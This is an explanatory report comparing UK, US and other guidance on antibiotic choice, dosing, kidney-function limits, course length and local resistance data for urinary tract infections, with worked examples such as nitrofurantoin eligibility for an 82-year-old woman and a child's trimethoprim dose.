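Guidelines disagree about how often men have an infection of the bladder alone. According to *The case for more prudent prescribing of fluoroquinolones in primary care*, the 2025 European Association of Urology guideline considers this uncommon and recommends drugs that penetrate the prostate well, such as fluoroquinolones (the class that includes ciprofloxacin) or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (co-trimoxazole), but requires susceptibility testing to justify their use. The 2025 US guideline accepts that a man without fever can have simple cystitis.

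If the European view is right, nitrofurantoin will leave bacteria behind in some men and the infection will return. If the American view is right, many men would take a riskier drug for no benefit. Most of the research behind UKHSA's guide comes from women, so it does little to show which view is right. The decision is easier when a man has a fever, because UKHSA considers that fever with urinary symptoms strongly suggests an infected prostate or kidney.

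### Age, allergy and other illnesses

Age affects the choice of drug mainly through other things that change with it. Older people are more likely to have resistant bacteria and weak kidneys, and to take many medicines. NICE recommends referring babies under three months to a specialist for intravenous treatment.

Penicillin allergy rules out several of the alternatives, and not all of them are easy to recognise as penicillins by name. Amoxicillin is familiar as a penicillin, but pivmecillinam is much less so, and NICE adds "(a penicillin)" after its name. A system that shortens the entry to "pivmecillinam 400 mg" removes the entry's only warning.

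Kidney disease affects whether doctors can use nitrofurantoin because the drug reaches the urine through the kidneys. NICE recommends it if the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is at least 45 ml per minute. Between 30 and 44, doctors may use it with caution against bacteria that resist several drugs, if the benefit outweighs the risk. NICE does not use diabetes as a criterion for choosing a drug for cystitis. An abnormal urinary tract or a weakened immune system raises the risk of complications, which NICE advises considering when deciding whether a woman can wait before taking an antibiotic.

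### Other medicines

The antibiotic trimethoprim also blocks sodium channels in the final part of the kidney's tubules, so they remove less potassium from the blood, according to the NHS's *Trimethoprim sulfamethoxazole and risk of sudden death among patients taking spironolactone*. Too much potassium (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heartbeat. Several common heart and blood pressure medicines also raise potassium, including spironolactone and renin-angiotensin blockers such as ramipril and losartan.

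Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues (2018), in *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*, used British general practice records to compare other antibiotics with amoxicillin across 422,514 treated UTIs in 178,238 people aged 65 and over. In the two weeks after starting treatment, the odds of hyperkalaemia were 2.27 times as high with trimethoprim as with amoxicillin (95% interval 1.49 to 3.45), and the odds of a hospital admission with acute kidney injury were 1.72 times as high (1.31 to 2.24).

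The absolute risk depends on what other drugs the patient takes. For every 1,000 UTIs in this age group, using trimethoprim instead of amoxicillin would cause one or two extra cases of hyperkalaemia and two extra admissions with kidney injury. The figures were about the same in people taking a renin-angiotensin blocker, but in people taking both a blocker and spironolactone they rose to 18 extra cases of hyperkalaemia and 11 extra admissions with kidney injury.

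It is less clear whether the interaction kills. Crellin and colleagues' British study found no increase in deaths with trimethoprim, either overall or among people on renin-angiotensin blockers, whose odds ratio was 1.12 (0.80 to 1.57). *Co-trimoxazole and sudden death in patients receiving inhibitors of renin-angiotensin system* (2014) studied older people in Ontario who took these blockers and reported an odds ratio of 1.54 for sudden death within 14 days of a co-trimoxazole prescription, or about three deaths per 1,000 prescriptions. Doctors may have given co-trimoxazole to sicker patients, which could explain the increase. The British study reduced this bias by comparing only people with UTIs, but its interval extends to 1.57, so it does not exclude an increase as large as the Canadian one.

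In January 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's drug regulator, restricted fluoroquinolones to cases in which other commonly recommended antibiotics are inappropriate. MHRA's *Fluoroquinolone antibiotics* describes side effects in tendons, muscles, nerves and mental health that can last for years or become permanent. At least 1 to 10 people in every 10,000 who take the drugs have these reactions. People over 60 and people with kidney impairment have a higher risk of tendon injury, and doctors should avoid combining the drugs with corticosteroids.

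### The 2025 US guideline

In July 2025, the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) published a guideline that changed which urinary tract infections (UTIs) count as complicated. *The Wait is Over* (Pycraft, 2026) describes the old classification, in which an uncomplicated UTI was cystitis in a premenopausal, non-pregnant woman with no fever, diabetes or urinary tract abnormality. Kidney infection in such a woman had its own category, and all other UTIs were complicated.

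Whether a urinary tract infection (UTI) counts as complicated now depends on where the infection is. Barbara Trautner, who co-chaired the guideline panel, described a complicated UTI as "one that has progressed beyond the bladder" in WashU Medicine's *Trautner contributes to IDSA Clinical Guidelines for cUTIs*. Fever, pain in the side, bacteria in the blood or a urinary catheter makes a UTI complicated. Diabetes, male sex and a weakened immune system no longer do so automatically.

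For a complicated UTI, Trautner and colleagues set out four steps for choosing an empirical treatment, in this order:

1. **Severity.** The clinician decides whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the response to infection. Sepsis justifies a broader range of drugs at the start.
2. **Risk factors for resistance.** The clinician avoids any drug that bacteria from the patient's urine have previously resisted, and avoids fluoroquinolones if the patient took one in the past 12 months.
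3. **Patient-specific factors.** The clinician checks allergies, contraindications and interactions with other medicines.
4. **The antibiogram, only in sepsis.** An antibiogram is a table of the share of a hospital's or area's bacterial samples that are susceptible to each drug. The panel suggests consulting it if it is local, recent and relevant to the patient. For patients without sepsis it makes no recommendation, because it found too little evidence.

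Severity comes first because it determines how much risk of a wrong first drug is acceptable. If every patient received the broadest drugs, few would start on one that failed, but side effects and resistance would increase. The panel pooled seven observational studies and found that the odds of death were 1.56 times as high when the first drug did not work against the bacterium. The interval, 0.99 to 2.46, just includes no difference. The panel thought the figure was probably too high because its method left out studies that had found no effect.

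The recommendations on severity, resistance and the antibiogram are all conditional, with very low certainty of evidence. The one on patient-specific factors is a good practice statement, which has no certainty rating. That is reasonable, since no one would randomise people with a penicillin allergy to penicillin. But as a result, the guideline gives only a paragraph to the checks that would stop a clinician from directly harming a patient, and does not list drug interactions.

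The Hospitalist's *What's New in the 2025 IDSA Updates for Complicated UTIs* applies the steps to an 80-year-old man with dementia, fever and new pain in his right side. He has sepsis without shock, and he has worsened since starting ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, the day before. Four months earlier, his urine contained *E. coli* that made enzymes that destroy many penicillins and cephalosporins, but it was still susceptible to fluoroquinolones. The hospital's antibiogram favours carbapenems, a class of broad-spectrum antibiotics, so he starts ertapenem. By the third day, his cultures show resistance to fluoroquinolones. A system that used only the earlier culture might have recommended ciprofloxacin, which was already failing.

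The four steps do not apply to cystitis. All eight questions in Guideline Central's *2025 IDSA Guideline for Management of Complicated Urinary Tract Infections (cUTI)* (2025) concern complicated infections. A bladder-only infection in a man with diabetes now counts as "uncomplicated", so the new recommendations do not cover it. IDSA's 2010 guideline covered only women. *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* notes a similar gap in the European guideline, which does not explain how best to manage cystitis in people who are older, diabetic or immunocompromised.

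The change in definition can also mislead a search. Ten days before the US guideline appeared, UKHSA updated its guide, which still gives diabetes, pregnancy and immunosuppression as examples of complicated infection. Suppose a British doctor asks about a "complicated UTI" in a woman with diabetes and cystitis, and the system retrieves the US guideline. It may suggest a fluoroquinolone or an intravenous cephalosporin for a woman whose infection the US panel would not call complicated. Research papers are inconsistent too. According to *Urinary tract infection in adults*, nine of 14 studies that defined the term mixed features of the patient with signs of spread.

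Summaries of the new guideline differ on bacterial prostatitis. The Hospitalist's article describes it as outside the guideline's scope, while Pycraft lists it as a complicated UTI. Long, in *Guideline Update*, reports that the guideline mentions longer treatment for men with fever and suspected prostatitis but notes a lack of evidence on how long it should last.

### One question, four patients

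The table gives four answers to "Which antibiotic should I use for a urinary tract infection?" under English guidance.

| Patient | What decides the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman of 30 with cystitis | No fever, not pregnant, healthy kidneys | Nitrofurantoin, or trimethoprim if the risk of resistance is low; she may be able to wait |
| Woman 22 weeks pregnant with cystitis | Pregnancy, well before term | Nitrofurantoin now, after a urine sample |
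| Man of 70 with urinary symptoms and fever | Probable infection of the kidney or prostate | Cefalexin if the kidney is the likely site; hospital if there are signs of sepsis |
| Care-home resident with bacteria in the urine but no urinary symptoms | No sign of infection | No antibiotic |

The remaining question for the 30-year-old woman is whether she has an infection. UKHSA asks about three signs: pain on urination, a new need to urinate at night, and cloudy urine. Among women with at least two of these, 74% have a culture-confirmed UTI. Vaginal discharge suggests another cause, since 75 to 80% of people who have it do not have a UTI.

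NICE recommends antibiotics for the pregnant woman even if she feels well, because bacteria in the urine during pregnancy raise the risk of kidney infection and premature birth. If she has signs of kidney infection, NICE's first-choice tablet is cefalexin, and it advises her doctor to consider referring her or seeking specialist advice.

The man of 70 would get a different recommendation in the United States. If he had no sepsis and could take tablets, Trautner and colleagues would prefer a fluoroquinolone or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with oral cephalosporins as alternatives. In most studies of patients who switched from intravenous treatment to tablets, those on cefalexin or co-amoxiclav did worse than those on the preferred drugs. NICE allows ciprofloxacin only if the other first choices are unsuitable, and cites the MHRA's warning. The Americans put more weight on cure and the British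 on rare but lasting harm. His age makes the British caution more relevant, and a recent course of ciprofloxacin would be a reason against using it again in either country.

Asking which drug to give the care-home resident is a mistake, because it assumes that there is an infection to treat. By the age of 80, about half of people in care homes can have bacteria in their urine without being ill. UKHSA advises against dipstick tests in people over 65 because harmless bacteria can turn them positive. It warns that antibiotics do not benefit people with these harmless bacteria and may harm them. Staff should suspect a UTI only if the resident has new pain on urination or at least two other signs, such as fever, new incontinence and new confusion. If the resident is confused but has no signs of a UTI, staff should look for other causes, including pain, constipation, dehydration, other infections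 and medicines. A factoid system that must always return a drug name cannot give the right answer here. This part of the UKHSA guide does not cover residents with a catheter, for whom the advice differs.

### Facts that the question leaves out

The four cases depend on about ten facts:

| Fact | Where the clinician finds it |
|---|---|
| Age | Record |
| Sex | Record |
| Kidney function | Record, if someone has tested it |
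| Other illnesses | Record |
| Pregnancy and week | Asking, sometimes the record |
| Allergies | Record and asking |
| Other medicines | Record and asking |
| Recent antibiotics and earlier cultures | Record and asking |
| Symptoms, including fever and pain in the side | Asking and examining |
| Severity | Examining, with blood tests if sepsis is possible |

The question "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" includes none of these patient details, while "Man of 70 with fever" includes two and part of a third. The most common type of question in Ely and colleagues' collection, "What is the drug of choice for condition x?", also leaves out the patient, although some doctors may have mentioned details that the classification removed.

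Software connected to the patient's record could fill in up to eight of the ten, but not reliably. Crellin and colleagues studied UTIs in people aged 65 or older, and even in this group 19% of the infections were in patients with no kidney test on record. Trautner and colleagues note that a clinician may not see earlier cultures or prescriptions from another health system, and that patients often cannot name the antibiotic they took. Symptoms and severity have to come from the consultation.

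### Whether the clinician already knows

A clinician could reply that a drug name is enough and the answer should leave these details out, because the doctor asking has usually met the patient, knows that she is pregnant, and can see her medicines on the screen.

British doctors prescribed trimethoprim only slightly less often to people on medicines that raise potassium, which suggests that many did not take the interaction into account. Calculated from the figures in Crellin and colleagues, they chose it for 61% of UTIs in people who took neither a renin-angiotensin blocker nor a potassium-sparing diuretic such as spironolactone, 58% in people who took one of these, and 55% in people who took both. At the extra rates that the study estimated, the 3,440 courses of trimethoprim given to people who took both would have caused about 60 more cases of hyperkalaemia and nearly 40 more admissions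 with kidney injury than amoxicillin.

Similarly, about 13% of nitrofurantoin courses went to people whose last recorded eGFR was below 45, compared with 14% of courses of all five antibiotics. In 1,781 cases the eGFR was below 30, the lowest level at which NICE now allows the drug, even with caution.

These figures do not prove that doctors overlooked anything. The prescriptions date from 1997 to 2015, before the current guideline and the study. A doctor might have known about the interaction and accepted the risk. That is defensible for a patient on a single blocker, whose extra risk is one or two cases in a thousand, but harder to defend for a patient on both medicines. The study did not examine allergies and included nobody young enough to be pregnant. Doctors may well be better at remembering allergies and pregnancy.

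Still, the patients' other medicines were in the same records as the prescriptions, and they made little difference to the choice of antibiotic. A prescriber may know that a patient takes spironolactone but not remember, in a short consultation, that it interacts with trimethoprim. An answer can remind them without repeating the patient's details by adding a few words to the drug's name, such as "avoid with spironolactone, or check potassium".

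## Dose, timing and length of treatment

A drug that suits the patient can still fail or cause harm if the rest of the prescription is wrong. A full prescription includes the drug, its form, the amount per dose, the frequency, the route and the length of the course, whereas "trimethoprim 200mg" includes only the drug and the amount per dose.

### Form, frequency and route

NICE's two adult regimens for nitrofurantoin both supply 200 mg a day, but the modified-release form releases the drug slowly. If an answer leaves out "modified-release", a patient could take 100 mg of the ordinary form twice a day, getting a larger dose at once and waiting longer for the next.

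Faster absorption of nitrofurantoin seems to cause more side effects. A document from Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes a trial in which 88 women took 100 mg of the drug four times a day for 14 days, as either large crystals or small ones, which enter the blood faster. Side effects occurred in 39% of the women on small crystals and 17% of those on large ones. The large crystals also cured more women, 86% against 76%, but that is a difference of only four or five women.

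According to the US label, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Macrobid*, patients should take modified-release nitrofurantoin with food. Medsafe's *Spotlight on nitrofurantoin* (2020) reports that antacids containing magnesium trisilicate reduce the drug's absorption.

The dose can vary greatly with the route, so the name "fosfomycin" alone doesn't specify a dose. For cystitis, NICE's dose is a single 3 g sachet by mouth. In a trial in complicated UTI that Trautner and colleagues reviewed, patients received 6 g into a vein every eight hours, or 18 g a day.

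### Two estimates of kidney function

The right dose also depends on how fast the kidneys clear the drug. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests they are filtering poorly. Measuring filtration directly is slow and expensive, so doctors estimate it from the creatinine level.

The older estimate is creatinine clearance, from a formula that Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976. Tufts Medicine's *Estimating equations* gives it as:

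**Creatinine clearance** = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for a woman

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The result is in ml per minute.

The newer estimate, eGFR, uses creatinine, age and sex but not weight. Most laboratories calculate it with a version of the CKD-EPI equation, named after the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the version in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* simplifies to:

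**eGFR (2021)** = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, given in QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)*, has the same structure as the 2021 version but slightly different numbers (141, −1.209, 0.993 and 1.018). It also multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients, a step the 2021 version dropped.

Take a woman of 82 who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL (about 106 µmol/L, the unit British laboratories use).

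| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine clearance | (58 × 55) ÷ (72 × 1.2) × 0.85 | 31.4 ml/min |
| eGFR, 2021 equation | 142 × 0.5237 × 0.6005 × 1.012 | 45.2 ml/min per 1.73 m² |
| eGFR, 2009 equation, without the race multiplier | 141 × 0.5212 × 0.5621 × 1.018 | 42.1 ml/min per 1.73 m² |

Much of the gap comes from age. Between ages 40 and 82, with weight and creatinine unchanged, creatinine clearance falls by 42% and the 2021 eGFR by only 23%. Body size explains some of the rest. Laboratories report eGFR for a standard body surface area of 1.73 m², and this woman's is smaller. If she is 155 cm tall, the formula in the National Kidney Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions About GFR Estimates* gives a surface area of about 1.53 m². Multiplying her eGFR of 45.2 by 1.53 ÷ 1.73 gives a filtration rate for her body size of about 40 ml per minute.

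Authorities disagree about which estimate to use for someone like her. The UK regulator, the MHRA, advised doctors in *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* (2019) to adjust doses by creatinine clearance for patients aged 75 and over. It cited a study of 80 general practices in which eGFR overestimated kidney function in up to 58% of people aged 85 and over.

In June 2026, five US pharmacy organisations backed the opposite policy in a National Kidney Foundation statement (2026). They want pharmacists to replace Cockcroft–Gault with the 2021 eGFR, adjusted for body surface. Cockcroft and Gault derived their equation from data on 249 white men and guessed the adjustment for women. Laboratories have since standardised their creatinine tests, which lowered the average reading by 12% and so raised calculated clearance.

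The case for eGFR is stronger on accuracy, because researchers checked the newer equations against measured filtration in thousands of people. The British figure of 58% is weaker evidence against eGFR if the comparison was with Cockcroft–Gault, the formula in dispute. But only 80 to 90% of eGFR estimates fall within 30% of the measured value, so an individual's result of 45 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 65. EMJ's *eGFR equations vs measured GFR in CKD study* also reports that all five equations tested in 15,879 British adults overestimated measured filtration on average.

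### Whether this woman can take nitrofurantoin

Suppose the 82-year-old woman has cystitis. Four published kidney-function limits for nitrofurantoin apply to her, two based on creatinine clearance and two on eGFR. The US label rules out the drug if creatinine clearance is below 60, and Medsafe rules it out if eGFR is below 60. NICE's limit is an eGFR of 45, but it allows cautious use from 30 to 44. The Beers criteria, the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that older people should usually avoid, set the limit at a creatinine clearance of 30, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Antimicrobial Agents Included in the American Geriatrics Society's 2023 Updated Beer's Criteria*.

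| Limit | Her figure | Nitrofurantoin? |
|---|---|---|
| US label: clearance of at least 60 | 31 | No |
| Medsafe: eGFR of at least 60 | 42 or 45 | No |
| NICE: eGFR of at least 45, by the 2009 equation | 42 | Only with caution, against multidrug-resistant bacteria |
| NICE: eGFR of at least 45, by the 2021 equation | 45 | Yes, narrowly |
| Beers criteria: clearance of at least 30 | 31 | Yes, narrowly |

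In Britain, the UK Kidney Association's *Measurement of kidney function* tells laboratories to use the 2009 equation rather than the 2021 one, so her doctor would see an eGFR of 42 and would normally choose another drug. Her creatinine clearance also falls in the range that calls for caution.

An American doctor could reach either answer, depending on whether they follow the label or the Beers criteria. Laboratories also use different equations. A pharmacist told HCPLive (2026) that about two-thirds of clinical laboratories had moved to the newer one.

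Small changes would also alter the result. On her 83rd birthday, with the same creatinine, her 2021 eGFR would drop to 44.9, just under NICE's limit. If she lost 3 kg, her creatinine clearance would be 29.7, just under the Beers limit. Software that applies these limits needs to show the estimate, the equation and the limit together so that the clinician can see how close the decision was. For estimates near a cut-off, *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, suggests an equation that adds cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

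### Why the limits differ

Every kidney-function limit for nitrofurantoin is based on the same two concerns. Weak kidneys put less of the drug into the urine, so it may not cure the infection, and they leave more in the blood, where it can damage nerves and other organs. The disagreement is about how weak the kidneys must be before either effect becomes serious.

The creatinine clearance limit of 60 mL/min for nitrofurantoin has a weak basis. According to *Myth Busting in Infectious Diseases*, an American label set the limit at 40 in 1988, and it had risen to 60 by 2003. The higher limit appears to come from small studies of the 1950s and 1960s, many of which gave a single dose of older formulations that the body absorbed poorly. Those studies did not establish a clear link between clearance and cure. Oplinger and Andrews (2013) looked for the evidence in *Nitrofurantoin Contraindication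 in Patients with a Creatinine Clearance Below 60 mL/min* and considered a limit of 40 reasonable for a course of up to a week.

In Britain, the MHRA's *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014) replaced the limit of a clearance of 60 with an eGFR of 45. Besides the kidney evidence, the regulator considered growing resistance to trimethoprim and amoxicillin, and the gut infections that broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause. The American Geriatrics Society lowered the Beers limit from 60 to 30 in 2015.

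Medsafe looked at much of the same research and kept 60. Its review, Medsafe's *Update on Nitrofurantoin Use in Renal Impairment* (2019), summarises the main studies, all of them observational:

- **Dutch primary care.** Geerts and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness and adverse events of nitrofurantoin in women with urinary tract infection*, followed 21,317 women on nitrofurantoin. Those with weak kidneys were not significantly more likely to need a second antibiotic, but were more likely to go to hospital with a serious side effect, such as a lung reaction.
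- **Ontario.** Singh and colleagues compared women with a median eGFR of 38 and women with a median of 69. In both groups nitrofurantoin failed more often than ciprofloxacin, so weak kidneys did not explain the difference.
- **California.** Among older patients studied by Santos and colleagues, 2.9% of those with a clearance of 30 or less needed another antibiotic within 21 days, against 3.4% of those at 60 or more.
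- **England.** Ahmed and colleagues matched older people on nitrofurantoin with similar people on trimethoprim. At an eGFR of 30 to 44, the odds of hospital admission for acute kidney injury were about half as high with nitrofurantoin (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.73).

The English study is most relevant to the 82-year-old woman, because a doctor who withholds nitrofurantoin has to give her something else. If that is trimethoprim, the risk to her kidneys may be greater. But the study could not measure lung or liver damage, and widespread resistance to trimethoprim may have made nitrofurantoin look more effective by comparison. Doctors in all four places may also have kept nitrofurantoin from their frailest patients.

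Randomised evidence is sparse. *Subgroup Analysis of Pooled Phase 3 Efficacy Data From Two Randomized Trials* compared nitrofurantoin with the newer antibiotic gepotidacin. Even when the bacteria were susceptible, nitrofurantoin succeeded in 40.9% of participants aged 65 and over and 47.0% of those aged 18 to 50. Weaker kidneys could explain that gap, but so could other effects of age, or chance.

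On balance, the evidence supports allowing a short course somewhat below 60, but it does not show that 45 is safer than 40, or that 30 is safe.

### Children's doses and the slipped decimal

Children's doses usually depend on weight. For cystitis, NICE gives trimethoprim at 4 mg per kilogram twice a day for three days, up to 200 mg per dose. A five-year-old who weighs 18 kg therefore needs:

4 mg × 18 = 72 mg, twice a day

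NICE also allows a simpler dose based on age, which for this child is 50 mg twice a day. The two doses differ by 22 mg, and both are acceptable.

A misplaced decimal point can turn a 72 mg dose of trimethoprim into 720 mg. An adult would probably question a dose of several tablets, but a parent measuring a liquid has fewer signs of an error. British trimethoprim liquid usually contains 50 mg in 5 ml, so the parent would measure 72 ml instead of 7.2 ml. A check against NICE's maximum of 200 mg would detect the mistake, because a tenfold overdose exceeds it in any child over 5 kg. Software should treat such a result as an error and recalculate it, because reducing 720 mg to the maximum would still give the child nearly three times the right dose. The same check would not detect the opposite error, a dose of 7.2 mg, which would probably leave the infection untreated.

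Calculating a child's dose of nitrofurantoin also involves a change of units. NICE's dose is 750 micrograms per kilogram four times a day, so the same 18 kg child needs 13,500 micrograms, or 13.5 mg, each time. A tenfold error would give 135 mg, well above the adult dose of 50 mg, and NICE's table has no maximum single dose against which to check it.

Official doses for children also depend on the source, so a standard dose in one country may look like a calculation error in another. The 2019 Medsafe review compares 3 mg per kilogram a day in Britain with 5 to 7 mg in New Zealand. For this child, that is 54 mg a day in Britain and 90 to 126 mg in New Zealand.

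### How long to treat cystitis

For an adult with cystitis, the length of a nitrofurantoin course varies more than the daily dose.

| Source | Dose | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, non-pregnant women | 100 mg modified-release twice a day | 3 | 600 mg |
| NICE, men and pregnant women | 100 mg modified-release twice a day | 7 | 1,400 mg |
| SCOUT, the Spanish trial | 100 mg three times a day | 5 | 1,500 mg |
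| US label | 100 mg modified-release twice a day | 7 | 1,400 mg |
| UK product information | 50 mg four times a day | 7 | 1,400 mg |
| New Zealand product information, 2019 | 50 to 100 mg four times a day | 7 | 1,400 to 2,800 mg |

To isolate the effect of treatment length, a trial must compare the same drug given for different periods. SCOUT did this only with fosfomycin, and its results left it unclear whether a second dose helps. Its other arms differed in both drug and length, so they cannot show whether nitrofurantoin's advantage came from the drug itself or from taking it for five days.

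Age may affect how much treatment a woman needs. *Real-Life Comparison of Fosfomycin to Nitrofurantoin*, an observational study, found that each drug failed in 7.96% of women under 40. In women of 40 and over, fosfomycin failed in 8.31% and nitrofurantoin in 6.25%. A single dose of fosfomycin may therefore be enough for younger women and slightly less reliable for older ones, though doctors chose the drugs and may have given them to different kinds of patient.

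Three days suits a healthy young woman because the bacteria are in her bladder, where the drug collects, and because a failed course usually means only a few more days of discomfort. A pregnant woman's infection is also in the bladder, but failure could lead to kidney infection and premature birth, which probably justifies NICE's seven days. In a man, bacteria may also have reached the prostate, and extra days will not help much if the drug cannot reach them there. *Nitrofurantoin failure in males with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection*, a study of Dutch primary care, found that nitrofurantoin failed in 25% of men's episodes, rising from 13% at ages 18 to 39 to 29% above 80. Ciprofloxacin, which reaches the prostate well, failed in 10%. The study did not randomise the men and usually counted a change of antibiotic as failure, so switches because of side effects may account for some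 of the difference.

Longer courses carry their own risk. In the Californian study, older people who took nitrofurantoin for 14 days or more had a risk of lung injury 1.53 times that of people who took it for a shorter time (95% interval 1.04 to 2.24). Short courses can also cause harm. In 44% of 386 New Zealand reports of suspected reactions to nitrofurantoin, the reaction began within a week.

### How long to treat a complicated infection

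Infections beyond the bladder need longer treatment because bacteria in kidney tissue or blood are harder to clear. Trautner and colleagues describe two trials that compared ceftriaxone with ertapenem, both intravenous antibiotics. After three days patients could switch to tablets, and total treatment lasted 10 to 14 days. The drugs cleared the bacteria in 91% and 90% of patients. Both groups were treated for the same length of time, so the trials show that the drugs worked about equally well but not whether a week would have been enough. The 2025 US guideline suggests about seven days for patients who are improving on an effective drug.

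These trials used doses meant for patients with normal kidney function. A patient with a complicated infection and an eGFR of 35 may need treatment for the same number of days as other patients, but with less drug each day.

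## Local resistance figures: how they are made and how far they help

The right drug, given at the right dose for the right number of days, still fails if the bacteria resist it. NICE recommends trimethoprim when the risk of resistance is low, and judging that risk depends partly on local data from antibiograms. Laboratories compile antibiograms from the samples that doctors happen to send, and several steps in turning those samples into a percentage can change the result.

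### From a urine sample to a percentage

A laboratory can count bacteria only from patients whose doctors sent a sample. *Routine laboratory surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in community-acquired urinary tract infections* (Watts, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that English guidance asks doctors to send one if treatment has failed, if infections keep returning or if resistance is likely. Other patients usually start treatment without a culture. Doctors also vary in how often they send samples. *Use of antimicrobial resistance information and prescribing guidance* cites an English study from 2004 in which the rate ranged from 29 to 266 urine samples per 1,000 patients a year.

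The laboratory then tries to grow bacteria from the urine. In the Manchester laboratory that Watts and colleagues studied, a woman's sample was positive if it grew at least 100,000 colony-forming units per litre of a single organism. For a man the minimum was ten times higher. Only 23% of samples were positive. The laboratory tests the bacteria grown from each sample, called an isolate, against a set of drugs. For each drug it compares the isolate's response with a breakpoint, the cut-off between susceptible and resistant.

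A resistance figure can change when breakpoints or labels change, even if the bacteria stay the same. During the Manchester study, in the winter of 2017–18, laboratories following European rules grouped "intermediate" isolates with resistant ones. EUCAST now counts its middle category as susceptible.

Repeat samples can distort the figure even more. Suppose that ten patients have *E. coli* in their urine during a year. Nine of them give one susceptible isolate each. The tenth has two separate infections with resistant bacteria and gives six isolates in all. A paper on laboratory methods, *Analysis and Presentation of Cumulative Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test Data*, describes three ways to count them:

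- **Every isolate.** Six of 15 are resistant, or 40%.
- **One isolate per episode.** Two of 11 are resistant, or 18%.
- **The first isolate from each patient.** One of 10 is resistant, or 10%.

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American standards body, recommends the first-isolate method in its guideline M39, *Analysis and Presentation of Cumulative Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test Data*. The guideline is now in its fifth edition, which replaced one from 2014. CLSI also tells laboratories to update the antibiogram at least once a year and to leave out isolates from screening, because people without symptoms carry different bacteria from people who are ill.

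England's national database treats cultures of the same bacterium from the same patient within a rolling 14 days as one episode, according to UKHSA's *Antimicrobial resistance in E. coli bacteriuria in acute trust settings*. It keeps the most resistant result from each episode, according to UKHSA's *Antimicrobial resistance in E. coli bacteriuria in all settings*. If a woman's first sample is susceptible and a second, nine days later, is resistant, her infection counts as resistant in England but susceptible under M39. English resistance percentages will therefore tend to be higher than American ones, even for identical samples.

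### Small numbers

M39 advises laboratories to report only species with at least 30 isolates in the period, but an estimate based on 30 isolates is still imprecise. If 24 of 30 isolates are susceptible, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. With 240 of 300, the interval is 75% to 84%.

*Estimated Impact of Low Isolate Numbers* cites a study of 30 hospital antibiograms in which only 25% of laboratories kept to the minimum number of isolates. When there are too few, CLSI allows a laboratory to count a patient's first isolate in each 12-month period, according to *Antibiogram development for Australian residential aged care facilities*. A care home can then combine several years of results, but the older ones may no longer reflect its current bacteria.

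A separate antibiogram for one ward can also have too few isolates of most organisms. *Does local matter?* describes a cancer and blood disease unit that collected 522 isolates from 56 kinds of organism, of which only seven met the CLSI criteria. The separate table was still worthwhile for *E. coli*, with 102 isolates, because it showed more resistance than the hospital-wide antibiogram suggested, especially to fluoroquinolones. A broader table would have been more precise but less representative of the unit's patients.

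### Current rates

In England, 28.9% of *E. coli* from urine were resistant to trimethoprim and 1.9% to nitrofurantoin in the three months to September 2026, according to UKHSA's *Antimicrobial resistance in Escherichia coli (E. coli) bacteriuria*. The table lists these rates beside Manchester's, which count non-susceptible isolates.

| Place and samples | Period | Trimethoprim | Nitrofurantoin |
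|---|---|---|---|
| England, all urine samples | July–September 2026 | 28.9% | 1.9% |
| England, samples from general practice | July–September 2026 | 27.9% | 1.8% |
| England, samples from hospitals | June–August 2026 | 31.4% | 2.2% |
| Manchester, routine samples from general practice | November 2017–February 2018 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Manchester, four practices asked to sample every suspected case | November 2017–February 2018 | 28.2% | 0.9% |

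Trimethoprim resistance in England rose from 26.3% in September 2021 to 29.0% in September 2025 and has since levelled off. The rate is usually higher in spring than in early autumn, so the drop from 30.3% in June 2026 to 28.9% in September 2026 does not necessarily mean that resistance is falling. Much the same drop occurred the year before.

The English figures rest on about 90,000 tested isolates a month, so chance hardly affects them, but gaps in testing could. Laboratories tested 96% of *E. coli* urine isolates against trimethoprim in September 2021 and 88% in September 2026. If none of the untested isolates were resistant, the true rate in September 2026 would be 25%, and if all of them were, it would be 38%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is far wider than the margin of error from chance.

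Rates in other countries are hard to compare with these because studies sample different patients. *Uncomplicated urinary tract infections in Swedish primary care*, which sampled women with suspected simple infections, found low resistance in *E. coli* to every drug except trimethoprim. In the United States, *Outpatient Antibiotic Resistance Patterns of Escherichia coli Urinary Isolates* found that 25% of isolates from urology and kidney clinics were resistant to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. After adjustment for age, sex and year, these isolates still had higher odds of resistance to the drug than those from general family practices. Nitrofurantoin resistance was highest in cancer clinics, at 6%.

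Resistance also varies within a country. UKHSA's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) gives rates of resistant bloodstream infection for each Integrated Care Board, the body that plans local NHS services. North West London had 63.3 per 100,000 people, while Leicester, Leicestershire and Rutland had 27.4. A doctor cannot use these numbers to choose a drug for cystitis, because they count infections per head of population. An area with many frail residents could have a high rate even if its bacteria were no more resistant than elsewhere. The doctor needs the share of local urine isolates that resist each drug, which UKHSA also reports for each Integrated Care Board.

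### Why routine figures overstate resistance

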